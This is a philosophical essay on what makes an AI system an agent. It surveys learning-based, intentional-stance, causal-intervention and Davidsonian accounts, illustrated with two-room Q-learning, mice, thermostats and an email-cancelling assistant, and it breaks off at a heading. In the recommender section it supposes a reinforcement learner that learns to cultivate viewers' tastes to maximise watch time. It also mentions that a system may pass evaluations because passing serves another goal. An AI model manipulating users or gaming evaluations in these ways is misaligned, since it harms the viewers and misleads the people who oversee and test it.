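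A player learns a game with two rooms, using a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9. All its estimates start at 0. In the first room the player can *cash in*, which earns 1 and ends the game, or *advance*, which earns 0 and leads to the second room. There it can *collect*, which earns 10 and ends the game.

The first time the player advances, it earns nothing and enters a room where its expected reward is 0. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the estimate for advancing stays at 0. The player then collects a reward of 10, which ends the game. There is no later reward to count, so the error is 10 − 0 = 10, and adding half of it raises the estimate for collecting to 5. On the next pass, advancing leads to a room where the expected reward is 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and adding half of it raises the estimate for advancing to 2.25.

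| After pass | Estimate for advancing | Estimate for collecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| Many | 9 | 10 |

The estimate for cashing in goes to 0.5, then 0.75, and settles at 1. In the first room, the player ends up with an estimate of 9 for advancing and 1 for cashing in, so it advances. It chooses this move because of where it leads, although advancing has never earned it a point and nobody had to label it as the correct move.

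The player has to experiment. After trying each move once, it rates cashing in at 0.5 and advancing at 0. If it always chose the higher-rated move, it would keep cashing in and never discover that advancing is worth more.

Monte Carlo control reaches the same result without recording which state each move leads to. The system plays many games, averages the total reward that followed each move in each state, and favours the moves with the higher averages. Butlin still counts it as sensitive to instrumental value, because where a move leads affects the reward that follows, and so affects what the system learns. He excludes systems that only learn which of several fixed options gives the most reward, like a gambler comparing slot machines, because one choice does not change the situation in which the next is made. He also excludes programs that plan with a model of the environment supplied by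 a programmer, because they learn nothing.

*Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, a forum post concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, recommends the neutral word "policy" for whatever reinforcement learning produces, because "agent" assumes an answer to which training methods produce agents. Butlin's account also implies that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce an agent. It excludes, for example, a system trained by reinforcement learning on a game that always ends after one move.

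### Searching ahead and acting for reasons

DQN stores how good its moves are but not why they are good. Other systems learn a model of their environment and search it before they move. Butlin's example is R-Max, an algorithm that keeps one table of the states it predicts will follow each move and another of the predicted rewards. It works through every sequence of moves up to a fixed length, adds up the predicted rewards for each, and makes the first move of the sequence with the highest total.

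Suppose that the prize of 10 disappears after both kinds of system have learned the two-room game. The Q-learner's estimate for advancing is still 9. Each unrewarded trip halves its estimate for collecting, but its estimate for advancing starts to fall one trip later and takes six unrewarded trips to drop below 1. A system that searches a model needs only one trip. It records a reward of 0 for collecting, calculates that advancing now leads to nothing, and cashes in at the next opportunity.

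Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems which search ahead in this way can reasonably be described as acting for reasons. Such a system represents facts that count in favour of a move, given its goal, and makes the move on the basis of those facts. In the two-room game, the facts are that advancing leads to the second room and that collecting there earns 10.

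Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replies that this is only *goal-directed control*, which he places under a different one of his five dimensions of agency. A system has goal-directed control if it represents how valuable outcomes are separately from which outcomes its actions cause, and combines the two to choose an action. The Q-learner has only *habitual control*, because it stores the values of the actions themselves. Dung thinks that acting for reasons takes more than either, since a person's brain also runs such calculations without the person being able to reflect on or experience them. When Ruth reaches for the trackpad, her motor system may well compare possible paths for her hand, but she has no reason for taking one path over another that differs by a few millimetres. Dung therefore requires that the beliefs belong to the system as a whole, and that the system can reflect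 on its reasons as reasons and endorse or revise them.

A system like R-Max, or a more flexible descendant, could meet the first requirement. On the account of belief that Dung adopts, a system's information must be sufficiently separate from its motivation, and the system must be able to combine one piece of information with different goals and with other pieces of information. A table entry recording that advancing leads to the second room is separate in this way, because it favours advancing when there is a prize in that room and counts against it when there is a penalty. Dung thinks that some present or near-future systems that learn a model might be flexible enough to qualify.

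This separation also addresses some of the problems Ludwig finds in Dretske's theory, which ties a belief to the behaviour the believer learned to produce. Someone who believes that you have insulted him may hit you, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants, so his belief cannot get its content from a link to one kind of response. The objection applies to the bird, whose internal state leads only to pecking, but it has less force against a system whose model has no fixed output attached.

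Reflection is the harder requirement, and R-Max doesn't meet it. The algorithm compares moves but never evaluates whether a prize of 10 is a good reason to advance. However, Dung presents beliefs and reflection as together enough for acting for reasons, and leaves open whether a system could own its reasons in some less sophisticated way. A dog that goes round a fence to reach a bone probably doesn't assess its reasons, but many people would still say it has a reason. Dung's example of motor calculations is a good argument that comparing outcomes isn't enough, but it doesn't show that reflection is what else is required.

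### A recommender that changes its users

A system's outputs can change its later inputs without the system learning to exploit that effect. Suppose a video service has a recommender that learns to predict which video a user will click on next, and engineers train it further each night on that day's clicks. If it suggests many quiz shows, users may grow fonder of them and click on more of them the next day. After training on those clicks, the recommender suggests even more quiz shows.

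The recommender is still not an agent on Butlin's account. He says that even if AlexNet's outputs did affect its later inputs, its learning method could not exploit this, because training only compares each output with the correct answer for that input. The same is true of the recommender, which follows its users' tastes and shifts them as a side effect. If quiz shows gradually made people fonder of documentaries, it would keep suggesting quiz shows until their clicks changed.

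Now suppose the engineers use reinforcement learning and reward the system for the total time each user spends watching over a month. A quiz show has a 30 per cent chance of a click tonight. The first episode of a serial has a 20 per cent chance, but people who start it come back for weeks. The click predictor puts the quiz show first. The reinforcement learner can learn to put the serial first because it leads to more viewing over the month. In the same way, it can learn to cultivate whichever tastes keep people watching.

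A user might not be able to tell the two systems apart, and the first could do just as much harm. But they would respond differently to a change in the world, and another definition of agency is based on that difference. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts an idea from Kenton and colleagues that a system is an agent if it would change its policy on finding out that its decisions had different effects. Whether the click predictor is an agent then depends on which effects are considered. It would adapt if different videos started to attract clicks tonight, but not if tonight's videos started to have different effects on next month's tastes.

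The verdict is less clear when engineers try several versions of the click predictor and keep whichever produces the most viewing over a month, as they often do. No single version learns about long-term effects, but the engineers' choice depends on them. If that choice counts as part of the learning process, the chosen version's suggestions are partly explained by their effects, which brings it closer to being an agent. Butlin's definition doesn't specify where a learning process ends.

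### When the learning has stopped

Engineers often stop training a system once it performs well enough, then run it with fixed weights. If an agent must be able to learn, DQN stops being an agent once its weights are fixed. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) suggests such a requirement by defining agents as systems whose accessible history, adaptive repertoire and environment always influence their actions and goals.

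Butlin, by contrast, counts a frozen system as an agent, because he defines an action by its causes and the system's outputs still result from the right kind of learning. On this view, an untrained network that moves at random is not yet an agent, but gradually becomes one as learning comes to explain more of what it does. This view seems right, since a patient whose brain injury prevents her from forming new memories can still make a cup of tea on purpose. A frozen system may also be able to look ahead. In a set of slides, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin notes that part of the Go program AlphaGo evaluates possible future positions during play, with no reward signals or further learning. But a frozen system can fail badly when the world changes. If an engineer froze the Q-learner just before the prize disappeared, it would make the fruitless trip forever,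 much like the wasp with its caterpillar.

Defining action by its history has the strange result that two systems can behave alike although only one is an agent. An engineer could record DQN's moves and train a second network, by supervised learning, to reproduce them. Butlin holds that this mimic is not an agent, however well it plays, because it learned only by matching single outputs to right answers. The instrumental value of the moves explains only why the training data are as they are. But if the engineer instead copied DQN's weights onto another computer, the copy would have done no learning of its own, and it would presumably still count as an agent because reinforcement learning explains its weights. Reinforcement learning also explains the mimic's moves, though less directly, through the training data. The distinction is therefore thin, and it has practical consequences because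 developers can train a small language model on the outputs of a larger one in the same way.

Ludwig raises a similar problem for Dretske. If you learned that someone, perhaps yourself, had come into existence five minutes ago, you would still explain what that person does by citing their reasons, without feeling that a history of learning was missing. Butlin, by contrast, accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human that emerged by chance from a swamp would not immediately be an agent. He adds that accounts based on reasoning in the moment have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much of it.

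That shows that in-the-moment reasoning does not separate the two networks, but it does not show that training history does. DQN can also now make a series of moves that reaches high-scoring states from many different starting points, and AlexNet cannot. A good enough mimic could do this too. A system's training history is excellent evidence of how it will behave in untested situations. It is less convincing as a condition for agency, because a duplicate of Ruth would fail it while cancelling the same meeting in the same way.

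### From predicting text to completing tasks

A language model begins by learning to predict the next word of existing text. The feedback is the word that came next, and the model's guess has no effect on the text it sees afterwards. Butlin therefore classes such models with AlexNet. When people use the model, each output is added to the input, so the model extends its own text. Choosing a word for the sake of later ones would then help, but this training never rewarded the model for doing so. *instrumentality makes agents agenty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise argues that this kind of training gives a model no incentive to develop instrumental abilities that span more than a single prediction.

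Developers usually go on to train chatbots by reinforcement learning from people's judgments of their answers. Benthall and Clark compare this with the training of social media algorithms, since approval and disapproval buttons let a company push its chatbot towards whatever pleases users. They conclude that such chatbots are already agents in the textbook sense. On the learning account, it matters exactly what is rewarded. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides, summarises Butlin's 2024 verdicts. He counts chatbots with this further training as agents, with the qualification that the training works on one prompt at a time rather than on whole conversations, and chatbots without it as a borderline case, because a model may also learn from the text in its prompt.

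A chatbot's answer consists of many small pieces of text, and a judgment on the whole answer can reward an early piece for making a good ending possible. But if training stops at the end of each reply, it can't reward an answer for what the user says next. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot to cancel the Thursday meeting and there are two. Replying "Which one?" helps only after the manager has answered, so the reply earns no reward for that benefit. A thumbs-up for a single answer is like a click on one video in that it reflects only the immediate result, whereas a month of viewing also reflects later effects.

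Training on whole tasks removes the limit. Benthall and Clark observed in 2025 that "agentic AI" often builds on reinforcement learning. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, lists it among the main ways to improve an agent's policy and highlights hierarchical methods, in which a system learns reusable skills and one component plans while another carries out the steps. Suppose the email system were trained this way, with a reward of 1 if the right five people receive the apology and nobody else does. Opening the calendar earns no reward itself, but it makes the right addresses available. Runs that include it therefore succeed more often, and training makes the system more likely to open the calendar first. Opening the calendar is like the first move in the two-room game, and by Butlin's criterion the trained system does it for the sake of what comes later.

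A system built around a language model can learn from experience even when the model's weights are frozen. The survey describes "verbal reinforcement", in which a language-model agent reflects in writing on how an attempt went and uses that reflection to improve. According to the lecture slides, Butlin counts Reflexion, which is built to extract and use such lessons, as unambiguously an agent.

DQN was trained to raise a single score, but a language model may be trained on text, on people's approval and on completing tasks, which can favour different outputs. For example, the apology a rater most enjoys reading may not tell five busy people what they need to know. *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (Shea, 2025) argues that accounts of goal-directedness usually omit or underplay the need for unity of purpose. If Shea is right, learning to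 exploit the effects of one's outputs is not enough for agency when these forms of training conflict.

It is also uncertain how much of the email system's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. The text it first learned to predict includes many descriptions of assistants who check the calendar before writing. If it opens the calendar only because those assistants did, it resembles the mimic. Developers could find out by comparing how the model handles the same tasks before and after reinforcement learning. They could also train it in an office where the calendar is always wrong and the receptionist always knows who is coming. A system that learned from the effects of its own outputs would come to ask the receptionist, even if the assistants in its original text nearly always checked the calendar.

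## The explanatory account: agents as systems best predicted by goals

Butlin's account separates DQN from a network that copies its moves, because they learned in different ways. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett would treat them alike. He held that a system has beliefs and desires if an observer can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming it has them, however it came to behave that way. On his view, a duplicate of Ruth that appeared five minutes ago would be as much an agent as Ruth.

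### Three stances

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. An observer who takes the *physical stance* works out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics, as a cook does when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. An observer who takes the *design stance* ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips, though the prediction may fail if someone fills the clock with liquid helium.

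An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats a system as a rational agent. She works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and experience, and which desires it ought to have. Then she predicts that it will act to satisfy those desires based on those beliefs.

A chess player who assumes that her computer opponent knows the rules and wants to win can ignore most of its legal moves when predicting its next one, because only half a dozen or so have any merit. If taking her knight would soon lose the computer a rook, she can expect it not to take the knight. Nobody could predict the move from the voltages in the computer's chips, and tracing its program by hand would take far too long.

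The manager who asked the email system to cancel the Thursday meeting could predict from that goal that it would consult the calendar and write to the people listed in it. The design stance would have been enough to predict a script that sends a fixed apology. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

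The intentional stance also works on a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough, but an engineer who knows how the switch works gains nothing from this description. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett explains why with his "unity condition" in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different inputs. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but the goal of getting food unifies them. A thermostat's behaviour already has a single mechanical explanation, so it doesn't need a goal to unify it.

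Dennett accepts that the thermostat is a very poor case. It has no concept of heat, since the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold the room is, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. It also chooses its own fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device becomes harder to use for another job without rebuilding it, and it makes more sense to say that its internal states are about heat and this room.

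### Patterns that physics leaves out

Dennett holds that being reliably predictable from the intentional stance is all there is to having beliefs. An obvious objection is that a lectern would qualify. We could predict that it will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett replies that this gives us no new predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

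Another objection is that the stance may be only a shortcut for observers who know too little physics. Dennett imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street. They could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. But if they saw only particles, they would miss that countless other movements, or a different voice on the telephone, would have had the same effect on the market. Ruth could likewise have dictated her apology or telephoned five people, and either way she would have cancelled the meeting.

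Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, made the idea of a pattern more exact by proposing that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list, whether or not anybody has found it. For example, an image of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to transmit dot by dot. If the dots form five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits. Two people may find different real patterns in the same data, one simple with many exceptions and the other complicated with few, and both can make money by betting on the next dot.

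Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to one simple rule. In principle, somebody could arrange trillions of cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer could predict the grid perfectly by applying the rule to every cell for hundreds of thousands of steps, or she could notice the chess game and predict White's next move by working out the best one in her head. The second method would sometimes be wrong, but it would take far less calculation. The example is persuasive because the chess pattern exists even in a toy world with no hidden physics.

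### Weighing goals against mechanisms

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They compare two kinds of description. A *device* description is a rule that links inputs to outputs. An *agent* description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best available action towards it. For each kind, they average the probability that the possible descriptions assign to the observed behaviour, giving more weight to descriptions that were more plausible beforehand. If the observer starts with no preference between the two kinds, Bayes' rule gives:

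P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Suppose a robot crosses a room, and its exact path has a probability of 0.02 under the agent descriptions and 0.005 under the device descriptions. If the observer initially considers both kinds of system equally likely, the probability that the robot is an agent is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.005) = 0.8. Both likelihoods are low because any exact path is improbable, but the result depends on their ratio, which is four to one. An observer who initially believed that one such machine in ten was an agent would get 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.0045), or about 0.31. The definition is therefore relative to the observer's background knowledge.

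Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were to reach one of the balloons, and the device rules could use only the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device reading by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent reading by about 900 to one. They also favoured the agent reading when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the device rules predicted this detour even less well than the goals did.

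Two of the other results show the method's limits. It classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device, but staying near walls was not among the four goals, so the triangle had little chance of being classified as an agent. It also classified a triangle that moved at random as a device, with a probability of 0.92, although neither kind of description predicted the movement well, because the formula picks the better of the two descriptions even when both are bad.

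Orseau and colleagues suggest comparing systems in general by halving a description's weight for each extra bit of length. The thermostat is then a borderline case, because "heat when the room is below the set point" and "keep the room near the set point" are about equally simple. The mechanical description of the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a huge list of parameters, but its goal takes only a few words to state. The network can therefore count as an agent even when it runs without searching ahead.

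### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that a test based only on what a system actually does may classify a rock as an agent if it happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Their own definition depends, as with the video recommenders, on whether the system would change its policy after learning that its actions had different effects. The rock does not qualify because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

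The main example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. It has a 0.75 probability of reaching the side it chooses, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, a mouse that wants cheese will switch to choosing left once it has had enough trials to learn of the change. It will also switch if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice nearly always sends it to the side it didn't choose.

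The same method can identify the mouse's goal. If the experimenters make getting the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse should stop adapting to changes in the ice, because it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

Applied to a thermostat and a trained policy, the definition gives different answers depending on whether the system includes the process that produced it.

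| System | What changes | What happens | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The heater now cools the room | It still switches the heater on when the room is cold | No |
| Thermostat and its designers | The same, and the designers know | They design a different thermostat | Yes |
| Trained policy with fixed weights | The joystick works in reverse | It makes the same moves as before | Usually no |
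| Policy and its training process | The same, from the start of training | Training produces different moves | Yes |

Butlin counts a frozen DQN as an agent because of how it learned, whereas Kenton and colleagues would count only DQN together with its training. They regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. But a thermostat's designers would pass the test for agency without the thermostat, so we learn little about the thermostat itself from the fact that it passes together with them.

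A language model with fixed weights may adapt better than a frozen DQN when the consequences of its actions change. Kenton and colleagues point out that people are easy to test for this because an experimenter can tell them about the change. A manager can likewise tell the email system that the calendar's "cancel" button now sends a reminder. If the system then deletes the meeting another way, it has adapted without any change to its weights.

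The test requires experiments in which the system can learn about each change. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right agents, but their proof assumes that agents always respond in the best possible way. Ruth might violate this assumption by continuing to press the old button out of habit.

### What the observer has to choose

The causal test also depends on which variables the investigator includes. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every verdict about agency depends on choices of this kind. They call a full set of choices a *reference frame*. It has to specify:

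- **A boundary.** The thermostat might be the switch alone or the switch and its temperature sensor.
- **A way to identify the source of an action.** One option is to choose a set of causal variables and ask whether the action originates inside the boundary.
- **A standard for meaningful goals.** Otherwise a rock rolling down a hill has the goal of rolling down it.
- **A standard for adaptation.** A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, but always treats the same input in the same way. Whether it adapts depends on which of these facts counts.

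Abel and colleagues argue philosophically that agency is relative to a frame, but they have not yet defined frames mathematically or proved the claim. The dependence on a boundary is fairly harmless, because anyone who moves the boundary is asking about a different object. Their claim that the other choices in a frame are arbitrary is more important and harder to accept. Speed is also relative to a frame, but physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has a similar rule for agency.

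Some frames also predict better than others. An observer who predicted the rock's behaviour from its goal would expect it to find a way around a ledge, but the rock stops there. Abel and colleagues mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle for choosing a frame. If they adopted it, Dennett's criterion would decide which frame to use, though several frames might still do equally well. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment of external behaviour, likewise holds that one system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

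### Putting a number on goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how strongly behaviour points to a particular goal by calculating how much better that goal predicts a system's choices than chance does. Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction from the goal of getting cheese gives each choice an average log probability of −0.50, and a coin toss gives −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

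A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. In a larger grid, the best policy's score fell as the researchers made the goal easier to reach, because success was then weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that such measures confuse goal-directedness with ability. A system may try hard and do badly. They define goal-directedness as:

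GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (achievable performance − random performance)

"Achievable" means what the system could do if it made full use of its abilities. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Its measurements of the blocks are inaccurate, so it should measure each block several times. The researchers separately test how well it measures and use the results to simulate how tall a tower it could build. Suppose two random blocks give a tower of 15 cm on average, the model could reach 17 cm, and it actually reaches 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

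Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested in early 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. But the formula does not distinguish agents from devices. A working thermostat would score 1 for keeping a room warm, because it makes full use of its few abilities. The formula is more useful for comparing systems whose goal the tester has already specified.

### Everything maximises something

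Benthall and Clark's paving stone maximises its reward perfectly if someone rewards it for lying still. MacDermott and colleagues face the same problem, since any policy without randomness gets the top score if its goal is to produce the outputs it produces. They therefore define goals over variables other than the system's outputs, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. A system also scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect.

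The other tests exclude the paving stone. One compares description lengths, and a goal that merely lists everything a system does is no shorter than a record of its behaviour. Another is whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects, and the stone would lie still regardless.

Rajcic and Søgaard (*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, 2025) think such repairs leave deeper problems. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse looking for cheese and a mouse wandering about may behave identically. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, every route is equally good for reaching the black hole. These cases are less damaging if a score measures evidence of a goal. A score of 0 then means this maze has provided no evidence, and the experimenter can add cheese and watch again.

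Their point about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese or any food. The experimenter can swap the cheese for a nut, but after any number of swaps, she can still describe finer goals that fit all the results. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

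But how well a model fits is an objective matter. Dennett accepted that two interpretations of a person may predict equally well, with no further fact about which is right, and he held that this tie is a fact about the person. The problem of grain shows that we may not be able to tell exactly what the mouse wants from its behaviour, but the mouse still reaches cheese far more often than it would by chance.

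### The giant lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to some length. It looks up the conversation so far and outputs the stored reply. Blockhead would pass Turing's test, and a similar lookup table could run the email system, with a row for every calendar it might encounter. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), call the possibility of such a machine worrying and admit that it challenges any test based only on external behaviour, including their own test of intelligence.

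The usual reply is that nobody could build such a lookup table. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that a table covering every 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words needs 10^400 entries. Each additional word multiplies that number by 10,000. Scott Aaronson notes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that the table would not fit inside the observed universe. So if a machine that fits in a data centre handles long, unfamiliar conversations well, it must be using a method that needs less storage than looking up whole conversations.

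This is a good defence of behavioural tests in practice. It also fits the modest view in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) that the usefulness of the intentional stance is good evidence of real intentional agency. Dennett's claim is harder to defend because he says that predictability is all there is to having beliefs, so he would apparently have to say that Blockhead, if it existed, had beliefs.

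Compression doesn't easily rule out Blockhead as an agent. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* gives Blockhead a score of almost zero because Blockhead stores so much for each reply it can give. But that score counts what is inside the machine. Seen from outside, Blockhead's behaviour compresses extremely well, since "it is trying to give a sensible answer" replaces an astronomical number of rows in its lookup table. The comparison between agents and devices would therefore probably favour calling Blockhead an agent, and more clearly than it does for the thermostat.

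The causal test has a similar problem, because Blockhead can respond to a change in what an action does even though its rows are fixed. A message saying that the "cancel" button now sends reminders is itself part of a possible conversation, so the table has rows for it. Blockhead would respond to the message as well as a language model does, until the conversation became too long for the table. One could add that whoever filled in the sensible replies must have been an agent, but that puts the agency in the author rather than the table.

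### Whether the mechanism matters

People who deny that Blockhead has beliefs or goals usually think that attributing them requires some basis in how a system works. The philosopher Jerry Fodor wanted the pattern of a person's beliefs to match a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett replied that many small processes can together produce orderly behaviour without any of them resembling that order. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics, although those principles are not written anywhere in the bird. This answers Fodor's demand well, but it leaves room for the weaker demand that something inside the system must keep track of the world and guide its behaviour.

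*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect a link between an agent's behaviour and its internal mechanism. It proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and gives a procedure for extracting that model from the agent's policy. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) similarly argues that attributing beliefs and goals to a system is more plausible when it adapts robustly, because such adaptation suggests the system has a rich causal model of the world.

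The theorem is a strong reply to the claim that a versatile system might contain no information about its surroundings, but a weaker reply to the Blockhead objection. The procedure works from the policy alone, so it would extract the same model from a lookup table that implemented the same policy. It shows that the information is present but doesn't show that the system uses it to choose its actions.

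Examining a system's internals is also useful in practice, because past behaviour is a limited guide to what the system will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on such predictions, even for agents guided by a model of the world. Two systems may pass all the same tests and then behave differently when the situation changes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a system may also fail a test because it lacks ability, or pass because passing serves some other goal. The study therefore combines behavioural tests with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity.

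Probes still face the problem of grain. Rajcic and Søgaard note that a researcher looking for a goal inside a network must still distinguish it from slightly more specific ones, such as winning a tennis match from winning by a certain margin. But probes can reveal a difference that behaviour has not yet shown. This Thursday's emails would not show whether the email system represents who needs to know about the cancellation or only the list. If it represents who needs to know, it may go on to find an invitee whose name is missing from the calendar. If it represents only the list, it will write to the same five people.

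## The causal theory of action: beliefs, desires and intentions

Dennett allowed an observer to attribute beliefs and desires to anything whose behaviour those attributions reliably predict. On the stricter theory that the American philosopher Donald Davidson set out in 1963, behaviour is intentional action when a belief and a desire that give a reason for it also cause it in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this causal theory possibly the most widely accepted account of intentional action.

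### A reason that is also a cause

Ruth emails the five invitees because she wants the meeting cancelled and believes that emailing them will cancel it. Davidson called such a pair of desire and belief the *primary reason* for an action. The "desire" can be any favourable attitude, including a sense of duty or a passing whim, so Ruth may not care about the meeting but think she ought to do what her manager asks. Even if her belief is false, the pair explains why sending the email made sense from her point of view.

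Davidson's opponents, many of them influenced by Wittgenstein, agreed that reasons make an action intelligible but denied that they cause it. One argument was that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, but nobody can intentionally signal a turn without intending to signal one. Davidson replied that this confuses events with our descriptions of them. We call a burn a sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet the sunshine and the burn are still separate things.

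Davidson also argued directly that reasons are causes. Suppose Ruth wants Thursday afternoon free for a concert and knows that cancelling the meeting would free it. She now has two reasons to send the email, but she may have sent it only because her manager asked. Davidson's explanation is that, of the two reasons, only the manager's request caused her to send it. Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes need another explanation. A few say that Ruth would have sent the email even if there had been no concert, and would not have sent it without the request. That may well be true, but it is natural to think it is true because of which reason caused her to send the email.

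The theory also covers what people do by accident. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man alerted the prowler unintentionally, but this still counts as something he did, because the same movement was intentional under another description. Similarly, if Ruth's email wakes an invitee in Singapore, she woke him. On this theory, a system without beliefs or desires does nothing intentionally, so it cannot do anything by accident either. If its output removes the wrong meeting from the calendar, the system has not made a mistake in the sense that Ruth can make one.

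### Causing it in the wrong way

Davidson raised a problem for his own theory with the case of a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could be if he loosened his grip. This thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the man falls. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused his hands to loosen, but he did not let go intentionally. The theory therefore has to require that the desire and belief cause the action "in the right way".

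The same thing could happen in a language-model agent. Suppose the email system keeps a file of notes containing its goal of cancelling Thursday's meeting and the information that writing to the five invitees would achieve this. These entries push the file over its size limit, and the runtime crashes. When it restarts, a recovery routine sends everything in the drafts folder, including an old apology to the same five people for cancelling a Thursday meeting. The manager gets the requested result. If an ordinary server fault had sent the email, the case would be no problem for Davidson, because the goal would have played no part in it. Here the stored goal and information do cause the email and give a reason for it, but the system did not send it on purpose, just as the climber did not let go on purpose.

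Alfred Mele suggests that such cases go wrong because an intention must be the immediate cause of the action, whereas a crash and a recovery routine come between the goal and the email. But a lot of software runs between any goal and any email, so applying this condition requires deciding where the sending begins. Others require the behaviour to be sensitive to circumstances. The climber's behaviour fails this test because his hands would have loosened in the same way if the rope had been sticky, or if he had noticed a safety latch that made loosening them pointless. Harry Frankfurt similarly thought that what matters is whether the agent guides the movement while it is happening, and that it is a mistake to look only at what came before.

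Sensitivity is easy to test in software, because an engineer can add a sixth invitee and run the task again. A working system will write to six people, while the recovery routine will send the same old draft to five. But sensitivity isn't enough. If a technician read the notes after the crash and wrote the emails by hand, the emails would vary with the goal as they should, but the technician would have sent them. To exclude this case, a causalist has to add that the guidance must run through the system's own mechanisms, and then say what makes a mechanism its own.

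Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for beliefs and desires to cause an action. Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* defends his pessimism as containing a valuable insight. The lack of a definition matters less in practice than one might expect, because anyone can see without one that the crash is a deviant case, and a software log usually records more of the causal route than anyone can observe in a climber.

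A related problem arises when events depart from the agent's plan after the bodily movement. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. He fired intentionally but did not kill intentionally, because the death came about in a very different way from the one he planned. An AI version would be an apology that bounces from all five addresses and produces so many error messages that the organiser gives up and cancels the meeting.

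### Intentions as commitments

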